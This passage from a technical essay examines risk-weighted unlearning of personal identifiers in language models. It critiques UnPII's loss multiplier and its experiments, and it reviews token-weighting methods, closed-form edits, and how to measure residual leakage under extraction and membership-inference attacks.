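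$$\min_\theta\; C(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_i(\theta) \le \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \min\!\left(\tau, \frac{\varepsilon}{h_i}\right).$$

With $\tau$ at 1% and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 units, the limit is 1% for a gender with a harm of 1 unit and 0.01% for a social security number with a harm of 100 units.

A standard way to solve such problems is to give each item a weight $\mu_i$ and correct it after every round of training and testing:

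$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu_i + \eta\,(p_i - \tau_i)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. The weight rises while the item is above its limit and falls once it is below. A stubborn phone number can therefore end up with a larger weight than a passport number that the model forgot at once. Fixed weights can't do this, because they depend only on the type of identifier. Standards are better than weighting whenever each item has to pass a test, or when equally risky items differ in how hard they are to forget.

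The main drawback is the amount of testing. It takes about 30,000 failed attempts to show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 0.01% of the time. There may also be no usable model that meets every limit.

The developer also needs separate limits for different kinds of attack. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found that a model could fail to give a person's attribute but still name the person from that attribute. Some updates that suppressed direct answers also made it easier to confirm that separate observations belonged to the same person.

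### Dividing a fixed budget

Now suppose that the developer can accept a total loss of usefulness $B$ and gives up $u_i$ of it to forget item $i$. They want to solve

$$\min_{u}\; \sum_i h_i\, p_i(u_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i u_i \le B, \quad u_i \ge 0.$$

To see what the answer looks like, assume that each unit of usefulness lowers the extraction probability by the same proportion, so that $p_i(u_i) = p_i(0)\,e^{-c_i u_i}$. The constant $c_i$ is large for items that are cheap to forget. At the best division, an extra unit avoids the same amount of harm whichever item receives it, which gives

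$$u_i = \frac{1}{c_i} \ln \frac{h_i\, c_i\, p_i(0)}{\mu}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the value that makes the shares add up to $B$, and an item gets nothing if its share would be negative.

For example, take a social security number that does 100 units of harm and a gender that does 1. An attacker can extract either with a probability of 50%, $c_i$ is 1 for both, and the budget is 6. The best division allocates 5.3 to the number and 0.7 to the gender, which leaves 0.50 units of expected harm. An equal division leaves 2.5, and a division in proportion to harm leaves 0.60. The number is a hundred times as harmful but should get only about eight times as much of this budget, because further effort brings diminishing returns. An attacker could still extract the gender a quarter of the time, so the developer has to add the legal limit as a constraint.

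Budgeting is better than weighting when lost usefulness limits how much the developer can make the model forget, and when forgetting some items, such as names, reduces usefulness much more than forgetting others. The developer has to estimate each $c_i$, probably from short trial runs on a few items of each type.

Weighted gradient ascent instead minimises $\sum_i w_i \log p_i$. Under the same assumption, each unit of usefulness given up lowers $\log p_i$ by $c_i$, however small $p_i$ already is. Because returns don't diminish, the objective is lowest when the whole budget goes to the item with the largest $w_i c_i$, even if its weight is only slightly above the others. Developers normally stop long before that point, but the objective rewards further forgetting of an item just as much after nobody can extract it any more.

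### UnPII's multiplier

Jeon and colleagues multiply the loss of each item by one plus its PRI, written $R_i$:

$$L_{\text{UnPII},i} = (1 + R_i)\, L_{\text{base},i}.$$

The base loss can be gradient ascent, DPO or negative preference optimisation. The multiplier is outside the base loss, so it scales an item's gradient by exactly $1 + R_i$ in all three methods. The sigmoid functions in the two preference methods therefore don't weaken the multiplier, although the paper suggests they may.

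The last two columns of this table show each multiplier divided by the average over all 17 categories in the experiment, first with the original $\lambda$ of 0.025 and then with half that value.

| Item | Multiplier | Relative weight | Relative weight, $\lambda$ halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.173 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Name | 1.183 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Phone number | 1.404 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Region, gender, date of birth | 1.488 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
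| Social security number | 1.513 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Name, bank account number | 1.665 | 1.20 | 1.23 |

A social security number gets 1.513 / 1.173 = 1.29 times the weight of a gender. An organisation cannot raise this ratio to 2 by changing the scores, because the PRI is always between 0 and 1.

The multiplier only weakly corrects the differences that already exist under uniform forgetting. Gradient ascent can initially push fifty times as hard on a gender as on a social security number that the model knows better, and the multiplier reduces that ratio only to about 39.

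### Why a common factor mostly cancels

The average multiplier is 1.38, so UnPII increases the total loss by about 38% when all categories are equally common. Under plain gradient descent, this would have the same effect as a 38% higher learning rate. Jeon and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that largely removes this effect.

AdamW is a variant of Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to adjust the step size separately for every weight in the network. For each weight, it keeps a running average $\hat m$ of recent gradients and another, $\hat v$, of their squares. The update is

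$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by $c$ multiplies every gradient by $c$, and therefore $\hat m$ by $c$ and $\hat v$ by $c^2$. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the step stays the same:

$$\frac{c\,\hat m}{\sqrt{c^2\,\hat v}} = \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}.$$

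According to *Unit Scaling* (2023), the cancellation is exact if $\epsilon$ is zero and the factor is the same at every step. AdamW also shrinks all weights slightly as it trains, but this doesn't disturb the cancellation because *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) separated the shrinkage from the gradient step.

The relative weight of the items within a batch still affects training. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows this with three data sources on different numerical scales. Under a loss that gave more weight to larger numbers, the model learned the large-scale source first and the small-scale one last, even with Adam. Under a loss that ignored scale, it learned all three together in about 10 steps.

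Even relative weights may lose some of their effect under Adam, which rescales the update to each network parameter separately. If only social security numbers affect a particular parameter, their multiplier cancels there too. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, derived a partial invariance of this kind for networks that learn several tasks at once.

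UnPII gives low-risk identifiers less weight than uniform forgetting does, even though no multiplier is below 1, because the common factor cancels. A gender, for example, gets about 15% less weight. The developer therefore can't assume that a gender that met the legal limit under uniform forgetting still meets it under UnPII.

The factor doesn't cancel completely when it varies between batches, because Adam averages gradients over many steps. But the batches in this experiment could have introduced much larger differences. The smallest forget set has 17 items and the batch size was 16, so each pass through the set took two steps, the second with a single item. If the code averages the loss over each batch, that item had as much weight in its step as the other 16 combined had in theirs. Shuffling would give a different item this extra weight in each pass, but 20 passes are too few to even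 it out reliably.

### UnPII's experiment

Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on 1,700 invented question-answer pairs written by GPT-4o, 100 for each of ten single attributes and seven combinations. They used LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's original weights and trains small additional matrices. They then tried to remove 17, 85 or 170 of the pairs using each of the three base methods, with and without the multiplier. They ran every configuration three times and averaged the results.

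They report that the multiplier improved forgetting accuracy by up to 11.8%, utility by up to 6.3% and generalisability (forgetting similar items outside the forget set) by up to 12.4%. The harmonic mean of the three improved by up to 5%.

Their discussion of the results gives different figures. There, the gain in accuracy is around 5% at most steps, which is compatible with a maximum of 11.8%. But the gain in utility is up to 8% for DPO and negative preference optimisation, above the stated maximum of 6.3%, and the gain in generalisability is up to about 3% rather than 12.4%. The figures may refer to different training steps or baselines, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

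The "up to" figures are also the best results among nine configurations. If the multiplier had no effect and chance differences between the two versions had a standard deviation of 3 points, the largest of nine independent differences would still average about 4.5 points. In the smallest forget set, two items can change accuracy by 11.8 points. That set also averages one item per category, so it can hardly show whether the model forgets social security numbers better than genders.

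With gradient ascent and the 85-item set, performance declined with the multiplier, which Jeon and colleagues attribute to the choice of hyperparameters. When they halved $\lambda$, the score rose from 86.05 to 89.24. This is a surprisingly large effect, because halving $\lambda$ barely changes the weights. The ratio of a social security number's weight to a gender's rises only from 1.29 to 1.33, and no category's relative weight changes by more than about 8%. Either the method is very sensitive to its weights or much of the difference is noise. If a change this small can move the score by 3 points, a 5% gain from the multiplier isn't strong evidence that risk matters.

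Some results are more encouraging. When Jeon and colleagues drew new forget sets, the scores were similar in most cases. When removing 170 items, DPO declined sharply after a certain point, while the weighted version declined more gradually. A larger step size would probably have made the decline steeper, so unless the difference arose by chance, the multiplier did more there than speed up training.

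Training took 27.5% longer on average, mostly because of the calls to GPT-4o mini that detected identifiers in the model's output. A developer who already knows the type of each item could look up the scores beforehand and avoid nearly all of the extra time.

The detection step may also have changed the item weights during training. Jeon and colleagues mention 320 calls, which matches one call per item over 20 steps with batches of 16. If they rescored the model's output at every step, an item's multiplier would fall to 1 once the model stopped producing identifiers in response to that item. Part of the gain could then come from giving less weight to forgotten items, which improves unlearning whether or not the weights reflect risk.

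### The missing controls

The experiment compares risk weights with no weights, so it can't separate the effect of risk from other effects of changing the loss. Three more comparisons would do this:

- Shuffled weights would assign the same 17 multipliers to the categories at random. If they worked equally well, the risk scores would have contributed nothing.
- Constant weights would multiply every item's loss by 1.38. With AdamW they should make almost no difference, and if they did, the overall size of the loss would explain part of the gain.
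- A tuned learning rate would give the unweighted methods the best chance to match the result. Jeon and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, although the best value may differ between methods.

Other studies suggest that these controls could change the conclusion. Elich and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each method on standard image tasks. With Adam, adding up the losses without weighting them was among the best options in three of four set-ups. They also cite several papers in which random or constant weights were competitive with carefully designed ones. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) found in *Learning What to Forget* that several older unlearning methods performed much better than previously reported once they tuned each one properly.

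Testing larger ratios between the weights would also help. If risk weighting works, a ratio of 10 should protect social security numbers better than a ratio of 1.29, at least until the model starts to degrade.

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of how well the weighted and uniform versions forget high-risk items. Jeon and colleagues publish heatmaps of forgetting by category and note that gradient ascent with the multiplier forgets high-risk attributes slightly faster. But the heatmaps cover only the weighted versions, so they don't show whether uniform forgetting does the same. In slides for an April 2026 conference talk, they claim "superior risk-targeted forgetting compared to uniform baselines" but give no new figures.

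Weighting may speed up forgetting without improving the final result. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights on training examples affect a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can separate all the examples. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained this formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If the same holds for unlearning, a model that can forget everything will eventually do so whatever the weights, so the weights matter mainly when the developer has to stop early, which is the usual case.

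### Weighting by what remains and by what matters

Other researchers have weighted the loss by criteria unrelated to harm, with stronger results. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two such criteria. Saturation weights emphasise tokens that the model hasn't forgotten yet. Importance weights emphasise the words that carry the information in a sentence, such as the name of a university in an answer about someone's education.

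They marked the important words in the TOFU data by hand and by default gave them a weight of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the rest. For saturation, they used $p/(p+1)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. They measured how much of the text LLaMA2-7B could still reproduce after they tried to remove 1% of the data:

| Weights | Text to keep (higher is better) | Text to forget (lower is better) |
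|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.408 | 0.092 |
| Saturation | 0.386 | 0.057 |
| Both multiplied together | 0.428 | 0.065 |

Multiplying the weights preserved the most and removed nearly as much as saturation alone. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues say that saturation is better for retention and importance is better for removal. This is the reverse of these figures, so it isn't clear which criterion is better at which task.

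They then replaced the manual labels with a formula, $p^{5}(1-p)$, and added a retain loss. With 10% of the data to remove, this method left 0.015 of the unwanted text and kept 0.667 of the rest. Negative preference optimisation left 0.095 and kept 0.642. Plain gradient ascent removed all the unwanted text but kept only 0.210 of the rest.

Yang and colleagues also found that weighting individual tokens generally works better than weighting whole answers. UnPII weights whole answers, so in a sentence that gives someone's passport number, the word "is" gets the same multiplier as the digits, 1.513.

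### Learning which tokens to forget

Yüce and colleagues' method learns which tokens to forget during unlearning. It assumes that a model can forget a person's birthplace with little other loss, whereas forgetting the word "the" would damage its English. A small scoring function gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 based on the model's internal representation of it. The method alternates between updating the model and updating the scoring function, which learns to give higher weights to tokens whose removal conflicts least with the retain data. A target for the average weight keeps the function from selecting every token or none.

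They measured success as the percentage reduction in the model's score on the forget set minus the percentage reduction on the retain set. On 10% of TOFU, their method scored 78.1 with a 1-billion-parameter model.

A further test is more relevant to risk weights. Plain gradient ascent scored just 39.5 even with the correct label for every token, which meant it was applied only to the words that mattered. With the same labels, a loss that levels off as a token becomes improbable scored 86.2. It scored 41.5 without labels. Knowing exactly what to forget therefore helped little until the loss also had a built-in limit. A developer who puts excellent risk scores into plain gradient ascent may well get similarly poor results.

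Entropy is a less demanding guide to which tokens matter. It is high when the model spreads probability across many possible next tokens and low when one token has most of the probability. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by its entropy, then scales the weights so that they add up to the number of tokens in the answer. This keeps the overall strength of the loss the same, so the method partly includes the constant-weight control. After the method was used to remove 10% of TOFU from a model of 1 billion parameters, the model was statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one on TOFU's main test. Plain gradient ascent failed that test and lost slightly more general performance, 4.3% compared with 3.5%.

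Entropy could be misleading for memorised identifiers. A model that assigns 99% probability to a digit has low entropy there, so the digit may get little weight because the model has memorised it. *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) therefore combines entropy with a second signal, which is how much the probability of each answer token changes when the nouns in the question are hidden. In a question about one person's phone number, hiding the name should make the digits much harder to predict, so this signal would pick out the link between the person and the number.

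Applying gradient ascent only to the top 20% of tokens by this combined score raised the share of wanted text that LLaMA2-7B could reproduce from 0.418 to 0.630. The share of unwanted text fell from 0.163 to 0.072. Softer weights on all tokens helped less. Yang and colleagues found the opposite when they selected tokens by probability alone, so strict selection probably works better only when the tokens are well chosen.

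### Combining risk with the other weights

Risk weights and these other weights answer different questions, so a developer can use both. The gradient of expected harm suggests how to combine them:

$$\nabla \sum_i h_i\, p_i = \sum_i h_i\, p_i\, \nabla \log p_i.$$

Reducing expected harm directly is therefore the same as gradient ascent with a weight of $h_i p_i$ on each item, where $h_i$ accounts for risk and $p_i$ for saturation. As the model forgets a passport number, $p_i$ falls and lowers the weight, so the developer's effort shifts to items that an attacker can still extract.

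A token weight can then distribute the effort within each item. For token $t$ of item $i$,

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{h_i}{\bar h}\; a_{i,t}\; p_{i,t}^{\,\beta},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average harm in the forget set and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the model forgets. The factor $a_{i,t}$ measures how much of the information the token carries. It should average 1 over the item, so that having more important tokens doesn't give an item more weight.

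The developer has to be careful with weights that shrink when the model is almost certain of a token, such as the $p^5(1-p)$ of Yang and colleagues. A digit that the model predicts with 99% probability gets a weight of 0.0095, about a seventh of the maximum, which occurs at 83%. A risk multiplier of 1.29 wouldn't come close to offsetting this.

Saturation weights also depend on the prompt. The model may stop giving a number in response to the training question but still give it when an attacker rephrases the question. The weight would then fall too early, so the developer should calculate $p$ from several phrasings and use the highest value.

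Yüce and colleagues learn weights that could help with budgeting. They define a token's conflict as the smallest combined shortfall in forgetting the token and preserving the retain data. Dividing an item's harm by an estimate of this conflict would approximate the harm avoided per unit of usefulness lost. Calculating the conflict exactly would require optimising the whole model once per token, so a developer would have to rely on the scoring function instead. The method also needs a retain set, which Jeon and colleagues assume the developer doesn't have.

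### Adding weights to a closed-form edit

Model editing doesn't use an optimiser like Adam for its final update, so weights affect it more predictably. A developer can multiply the squared error of each new key-value pair in the MEMIT equation by a weight $\omega_i$. With these weights on the diagonal of a matrix $\Omega$, the same derivation as before gives

$$\Delta = (M_1 - W_0 K_1)\,\Omega\, K_1^{\top} \left( K_0 K_0^{\top} + K_1 \Omega K_1^{\top} \right)^{-1}.$$

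A single edit then moves the stored value a fraction $\omega s/(1+\omega s)$ of the way to its replacement, where $\omega$ is the risk weight and $s$ is large for a value in an unusual passage. If $s$ is 1, an unweighted edit ($\omega = 1$) moves the value 50% of the way, a weight of 1.29 moves it 56%, and a weight of 10 moves it 91%. Risk weights therefore make the most difference to values in boilerplate, which an unweighted edit changes least.

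The developer can also work backwards from a required standard. To leave at most a fraction $r$ of the original difference, the weight has to be at least

$$\omega = \frac{1-r}{r\,s}.$$

A weight of 99 leaves 1% when $s$ is 1, but a weight of only 11 is enough when $s$ is 9. In the limit of infinite weight, the layer returns the replacement exactly, as in ROME.

Doubling every weight changes the result, because it has the same effect as halving the constant that protects the old content. The developer therefore has to watch for damage to everything else the layer stores. With many edits at once, similar keys also affect each other, so the formula for a single edit is only a rough guide. A small remaining difference in one layer doesn't guarantee a low extraction probability, so the developer still has to test the edited model with extraction attacks.

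### Forgetting too much

A large weight can push an item's probability below what a model that never saw the item would give it. Koh and colleagues measured the average probability that models gave to the informative words in TOFU's forget set. When that set was 5% of the data, the average was 0.384 for a model retrained without it, 0.309 after gradient ascent, and 0.365 after their entropy method.

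Lowering a secret number's probability too far can reveal it. Suppose a token stands for three digits, and a model that never saw the number gives each of the 1,000 possibilities a probability of about 0.001. If heavy weighting pushes the correct one down to one in a trillion, an attacker who can see the model's probabilities can find it by picking the least likely option. Plain gradient ascent with risk weights would expose the highest-scoring identifiers most clearly.

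A loss with a minimum can prevent this. Yüce and colleagues use $p^\beta \log p$, which is lowest at

$$p = e^{-1/\beta}.$$

Below that probability the loss rises again, so training pushes the token's probability back up. A developer could choose $\beta$ for each attribute so that the minimum matches an uninformed guess. For a three-digit token this means a probability of 0.001 and a $\beta$ of about 0.145, and for a gender a probability of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of about 1.44. Multiplying the loss by a risk score makes the model approach the same minimum faster and lose more usefulness along the way.

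The right stopping point for forgetting is harder to find when other facts help predict the answer. If a first name predicts gender correctly 95% of the time, a model that never saw the person would guess correctly at about that rate, so lowering the probability of the correct gender to 50% would make this person stand out. The developer could estimate the stopping point by asking the model about invented people with similar names and backgrounds.

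## How to test whether risk-weighted forgetting works

Risk-weighted forgetting succeeds if the identifiers left in the model could do less harm than those left after uniform forgetting, with the model equally useful in both cases. Jeon and colleagues judge UnPII by a different standard. Their score, H-AUG, is the harmonic mean of accuracy $A$, utility $U$ and generalisability $G$:

$$\text{H-AUG} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{A} + \frac{1}{U} + \frac{1}{G}}.$$

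The accuracy term in H-AUG counts every leaked item equally, so a method that leaks social security numbers can get the same score as one that leaks the same number of genders.

### Forgetting people outside the forget set

H-AUG gives perfect unlearning a low score because generalisability ($G$) is higher when a model also forgets people outside the forget set. A model retrained without the forget set can still output everyone else's identifiers, so its $G$ is low. If its $A$ and $U$ are 0.95 and its $G$ is 0.05, its H-AUG is 0.14. A model with the same $U$ that refuses every question about any person has an $A$ and a $G$ of 1, and its H-AUG is 0.98.

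Other researchers count this kind of forgetting as damage. Ashuach and colleagues lowered the score of REVS when it removed untargeted identifiers. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with about as many documents to keep as to forget, and a method scores badly if it loses the documents it should keep. In *PrivUn*, however, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) agree with Jeon and colleagues. They argue that a developer can find only some of the private data in a web-sized training set, so forgetting should spread to the rest.

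Whether forgetting should spread to untargeted identifiers depends on the task. A developer handling one person's deletion request has no reason to remove a neighbour's occupation, but one who wants every social security number out of the model, including those nobody has found, should welcome the spread. Researchers can serve both by reporting the leakage of untargeted identifiers separately for each attribute. In a combined score, a method can make up for failures on the forget set by forgetting information about people who didn't request deletion.

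### Measuring the harm that remains

The most basic improvement is to publish each attribute's leak rate under both the uniform and weighted methods, so that readers can weight the leaks by their own view of harm.

To get a single number, let $n_a$ be the number of tested items of attribute $a$, $h_a$ the harm if one of them leaks, and $p_a$ the share that leaks. Let $g_a$ be the share that a model would get right without ever having seen the forget set. The harm-weighted residual leakage is

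$$\frac{\sum_a n_a h_a \max(0,\, p_a - g_a)}{\sum_a n_a h_a\,(1 - g_a)}.$$

Residual leakage is 0 if the model does no better than an uninformed one and 1 if every value leaks. Suppose a model still gives 5 of 50 social security numbers and 30 of 50 genders correctly. The plain forgetting rate is 65%, which looks poor partly because it counts all 30 genders as leaks. An uninformed model would get about 25 of them right, so residual leakage counts only the other 5 or so. If the harm is 100 for a leaked social security number and 1 for a leaked gender, the residual leakage is 10%, and 99% of that comes from the social security numbers.

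The harm figures used in the evaluation should come from a different source than the scores that set the training weights. If GPT-4o overrates how harmful phone numbers are, a method trained on its scores will put too much weight on forgetting them, and an evaluation with the same scores will count this as a success. Evaluators should also repeat the calculation with several ratios between the most and least harmful attributes, say 3, 10 and 100, because outperforming other methods at only one ratio is weak evidence that a method works.

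Researchers should also report the attribute with the highest leak rate above chance. This requires no harm figures, and it exposes a method that does well on average by leaving one type of identifier unprotected. But a maximum is very sensitive to noise. If 17 attributes with ten items each all truly leak at a rate of 5%, there is a 78% chance that at least one will appear to leak at 20% or more.

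### Chance levels and partly correct answers

A correct blood type is weak evidence that a model remembers anything, because a random guess among the eight types is right one time in eight. A random guess at a nine-digit number is right one time in a billion, so a single correct answer is very strong evidence. Blood types aren't equally common, and always naming the most common one would be right more often than one time in eight, so $g_a$ should come from a retrained model where possible, not from a count of the options.

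Partly correct answers also complicate testing. A birth year that is off by one is nearly as useful to a stranger as the right one, while a blood type is either right or wrong. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (August 2026) therefore uses a different error function for each of its four attributes.

| Attribute | Error function | Average error of a random guess |
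|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | 0.88 |
| Year of birth | Difference in years divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.49 |
| Postcode | Share of the six characters that are wrong | 0.93 |
| Social insurance number | Edits needed to correct it, divided by 9 | Below 0.90 |

The study calls the average error "forget quality" and treats higher values as better, but 1 is the wrong target for a birth year. A model that refuses to answer gets the maximum error of 1, and one that guesses at random gets 0.49, although neither has any information about the year. The study treats a score of 0.55 for negative preference optimisation as a sign that the model hadn't fully forgotten the birth years, but a model that was never trained on them would probably score about the same.

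An average error also doesn't show whether anyone's complete number leaked. In a test of five people, an average error of 0.33 on social insurance numbers could mean that every number had three wrong digits, or that three numbers were entirely right and two were almost entirely wrong. The second case is far worse for the three people whose full numbers leaked, so researchers should report the share of exact recoveries next to the average.

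### What auditors recovered

Most tests check the model's answer to a question. A model can refuse to answer while the value is still in its weights, so a refusal doesn't show that the value has been forgotten. The recoverability study measured how much this matters.

Its data consists of 400 invented people, one for each combination of 20 first names and 20 last names. Each person has the four attributes in the table, and the question about each attribute is phrased four ways, which gives 6,400 question-answer pairs. The researchers trained DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B until the models had memorized the data, then applied five unlearning methods to one attribute at a time. Auditors with full access to the model knew the questions and the format of the answers, but not the values.

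One of the methods was preference optimisation in the simple form that Maini and colleagues used, which trains the model to give refusals. These were its errors before and after the audit:

| Attribute | DeepSeek-7B before | After | Qwen3-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
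| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The auditors recovered nearly all the birth years and most of the digits of the social insurance numbers from DeepSeek-7B. The model still contained these values, even though it refused to give them.

An audit could in principle find the right answer by a lucky guess. The study is convincing because the researchers checked for this by running the same audit on a model that had never seen the forget set. Errors stayed the same for postcodes and social insurance numbers, fell slightly for blood types and rose slightly for birth years.

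Results from the other methods don't show that the most harmful attribute is also the hardest to recover. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs, the error for social insurance numbers fell from 1.00 to 0.11 under audit. After gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, the error under audit was 0.16 for social insurance numbers and 0.44 for birth years. The comparison between attributes is rough because the researchers chose the training settings separately for each attribute, and used 20 people for blood types and birth years but only 5 for postcodes and social insurance numbers.

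As training with gradient ascent and a retain set went on, the model's answers got steadily worse and the auditors recovered steadily more. Pushing a value's probability too low can therefore expose it in practice as well as in theory, which is a danger for heavily weighted items. Settings that resisted the audit often made the model much less useful.

### Shallow forgetting

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with real data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Enron emails and news articles and applied 19 unlearning methods. They then tried to recover the private details by asking directly, by adding a few examples to the prompt, and by training the model a little further on 50 examples. The table shows the recovery rates when the developer knew of 20% of the private data. The RMU method disrupts the model's internal representations instead of training it on particular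 answers.

| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% |

Chen and colleagues call this shallow forgetting, and point out that for 15 of the 19 methods the last rate exceeds the first by more than 50 points. That gap is a poor measure, since it is already 46 points for a model that hasn't unlearned anything. Comparing each rate with the retrained model's is more informative. After gradient ascent, the model has only 3% of the original excess leakage left when asked directly, but 87% after further training.

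RMU leaves 11% of the excess by the same calculation, but it cut the model's score on questions about the news articles from 27.4 to 8.4. The attackers also trained the models produced by gradient ascent, DPO and RMU for ten passes, but the retrained model for only three. With ten passes, the retrained model might have leaked more than 13.1%, which would put RMU even closer to the ideal.

A model that never saw an address could still produce it in 13.1% of cases after further training, presumably because company email addresses follow patterns. Even retraining a model without the addresses would therefore not meet a target of zero leaks.

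Forgetting also spread in this experiment to details that the developer hadn't targeted. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, further training recovered 53.1% of the targeted details and 53.3% of the ones that the developer didn't know about. The spread correlated at 0.73 with how similarly two items affect the model's weights, and didn't follow who had emailed whom. Giving social security numbers a higher risk weight might therefore also affect other strings of digits, so a test needs some of those among the items to keep.

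### Attributes that an average conceals

Neither study compares many types of identifier. *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models* (Parii, van Osch and Sun, 2025) comes closest. Its benchmark, UnlearnPII, asks ten questions about each of 225 invented people and covers 16 categories of personal information from general, banking and medical settings. It also includes paraphrases of these questions, questions that use one detail to obtain another, and questions that use a detail to identify a person.

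They also proposed an unlearning method that replaces the person's name with similar-looking tokens and trains the model towards the resulting confused answers. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the leak rate for direct questions was 0.5%, the same as for a retrained model. For reverse questions it was 4.5%, compared with 1.5% for the retrained model. An earlier version of the method leaked less on direct questions (0.2%) but much more on reverse ones (12.3%), so anyone testing only direct questions would have chosen the wrong version.

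The leak rate was zero for most categories on direct and paraphrased questions. The exceptions included occupation (9%), disease (6.7%), treatment (6.2%) and health insurance number (5.3%). A reader who saw only the low average would miss the leaks of health data, some of the most sensitive information in the test.

Parii and colleagues suggest that occupations and diseases are hard to forget because the model connects them with so much else. They may also just be easy to guess, since there are few common diseases. The paper doesn't break down the retrained model's leaks by category, which would have distinguished the two explanations. Nobody can guess a health insurance number, so its 5.3% leak rate is in some ways the most worrying of the four. That rate is also imprecise, because the forget set has 200 direct questions, or about 12 per category, and one value that leaked under every phrasing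 would typically add 8 points to its category's rate.

LUME has a clearer example of a guessable attribute. Its invented biographies include a birthday, a social security number, a phone number, a home address and an email address, and every email address has the form firstname_lastname@me.com. A model that has completely forgotten someone can still infer their email address from the biographies it retains, so a correct answer should not count as evidence of memory. The social security numbers all begin with 900, but this hardly matters because it only raises the chance of a correct guess from one in a billion to one in a million.

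### People that a random sample misses

Researchers usually choose the forget set at random. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* that this makes unlearning look better than it is for people with unusual data. They use "minority" to mean any group with a rare value, whether or not it is a social minority.

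Wei and colleagues compared three forget sets of equal size drawn from the Enron emails, where Houston's area code, 713, occurs 135,307 times and Allentown's, 484, occurs once. The first set contained random emails, the second contained the same emails with the rarest area code substituted, and the third contained emails that originally had rare area codes. Since the first two sets differ only in the area code, any difference in leakage between them must come from the area code.

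They measured leakage with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a text was in the training data, and compared the attacker's success with its success against a retrained model. For an unlearning method called SCRUB on GPT-2, the attacker did 17% better than against the retrained model on random emails, 25% better with the substituted area code, and 32% better on the emails with rare codes. Across six methods, several attacks and two models, the random sample understated leakage by at least 20% in most cases. But with gradient ascent on Llama-2 7B, two of the three attacks showed a smaller difference from the retrained model for the rare codes.

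This doesn't prove that an attacker could extract the phone numbers, because recognising a text is easier than reproducing it. Even so, the result is a problem for a risk score based only on the type of identifier. A rare area code narrows down where the owner lives much more than a common one, so people with rare area codes may be both easier to identify and harder for the model to forget. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst of the three cases. A test of risk weights could also sample rare and common values of each attribute separately.

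### Comparing methods at equal usefulness

A comparison of leak rates alone would favour whichever method damaged the model most, because a method can always leak less by doing more damage. Ramakrishna and colleagues used LUME to test gradient ascent, two variants with extra terms to protect the model, and negative preference optimisation. None of them removed the forget set while keeping the retain set.

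*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same researchers used the benchmark for a public competition with 24 teams. The final score was the average of three numbers: a harmonic mean of 12 measures of forgetting and retention, a membership inference score, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The organisers also required the larger model to keep at least 75% of its original MMLU accuracy.

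That requirement decided the contest. A team called SHA256 had an average score of 0.711, above the winner's 0.706, but its model's MMLU accuracy had dropped to 0.275, below the minimum of 0.371. The average didn't reveal this severe damage because good forgetting scores offset it.

The second-placed team, ZJUKLAB, had the opposite problem. It scored 0.944 on the 12 measures and 0.048 on membership inference. The organisers calculated the latter as

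$$1 - 2\,\lvert \text{AUC} - 0.5 \rvert,$$

where AUC is 0.5 if the attacker can only guess and 1 if the attacker always ranks training texts above unseen ones. A score of 0.048 implies an AUC of about 0.98 or 0.02. Either one gives the forgotten texts away, since an attacker who is nearly always wrong can reverse the answer. However, the organisers ran this attack only on Wikipedia biographies, so it reveals nothing about the invented social security numbers.

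### How many items a test needs

If a model leaks none of $n$ independently chosen items, the highest leak rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

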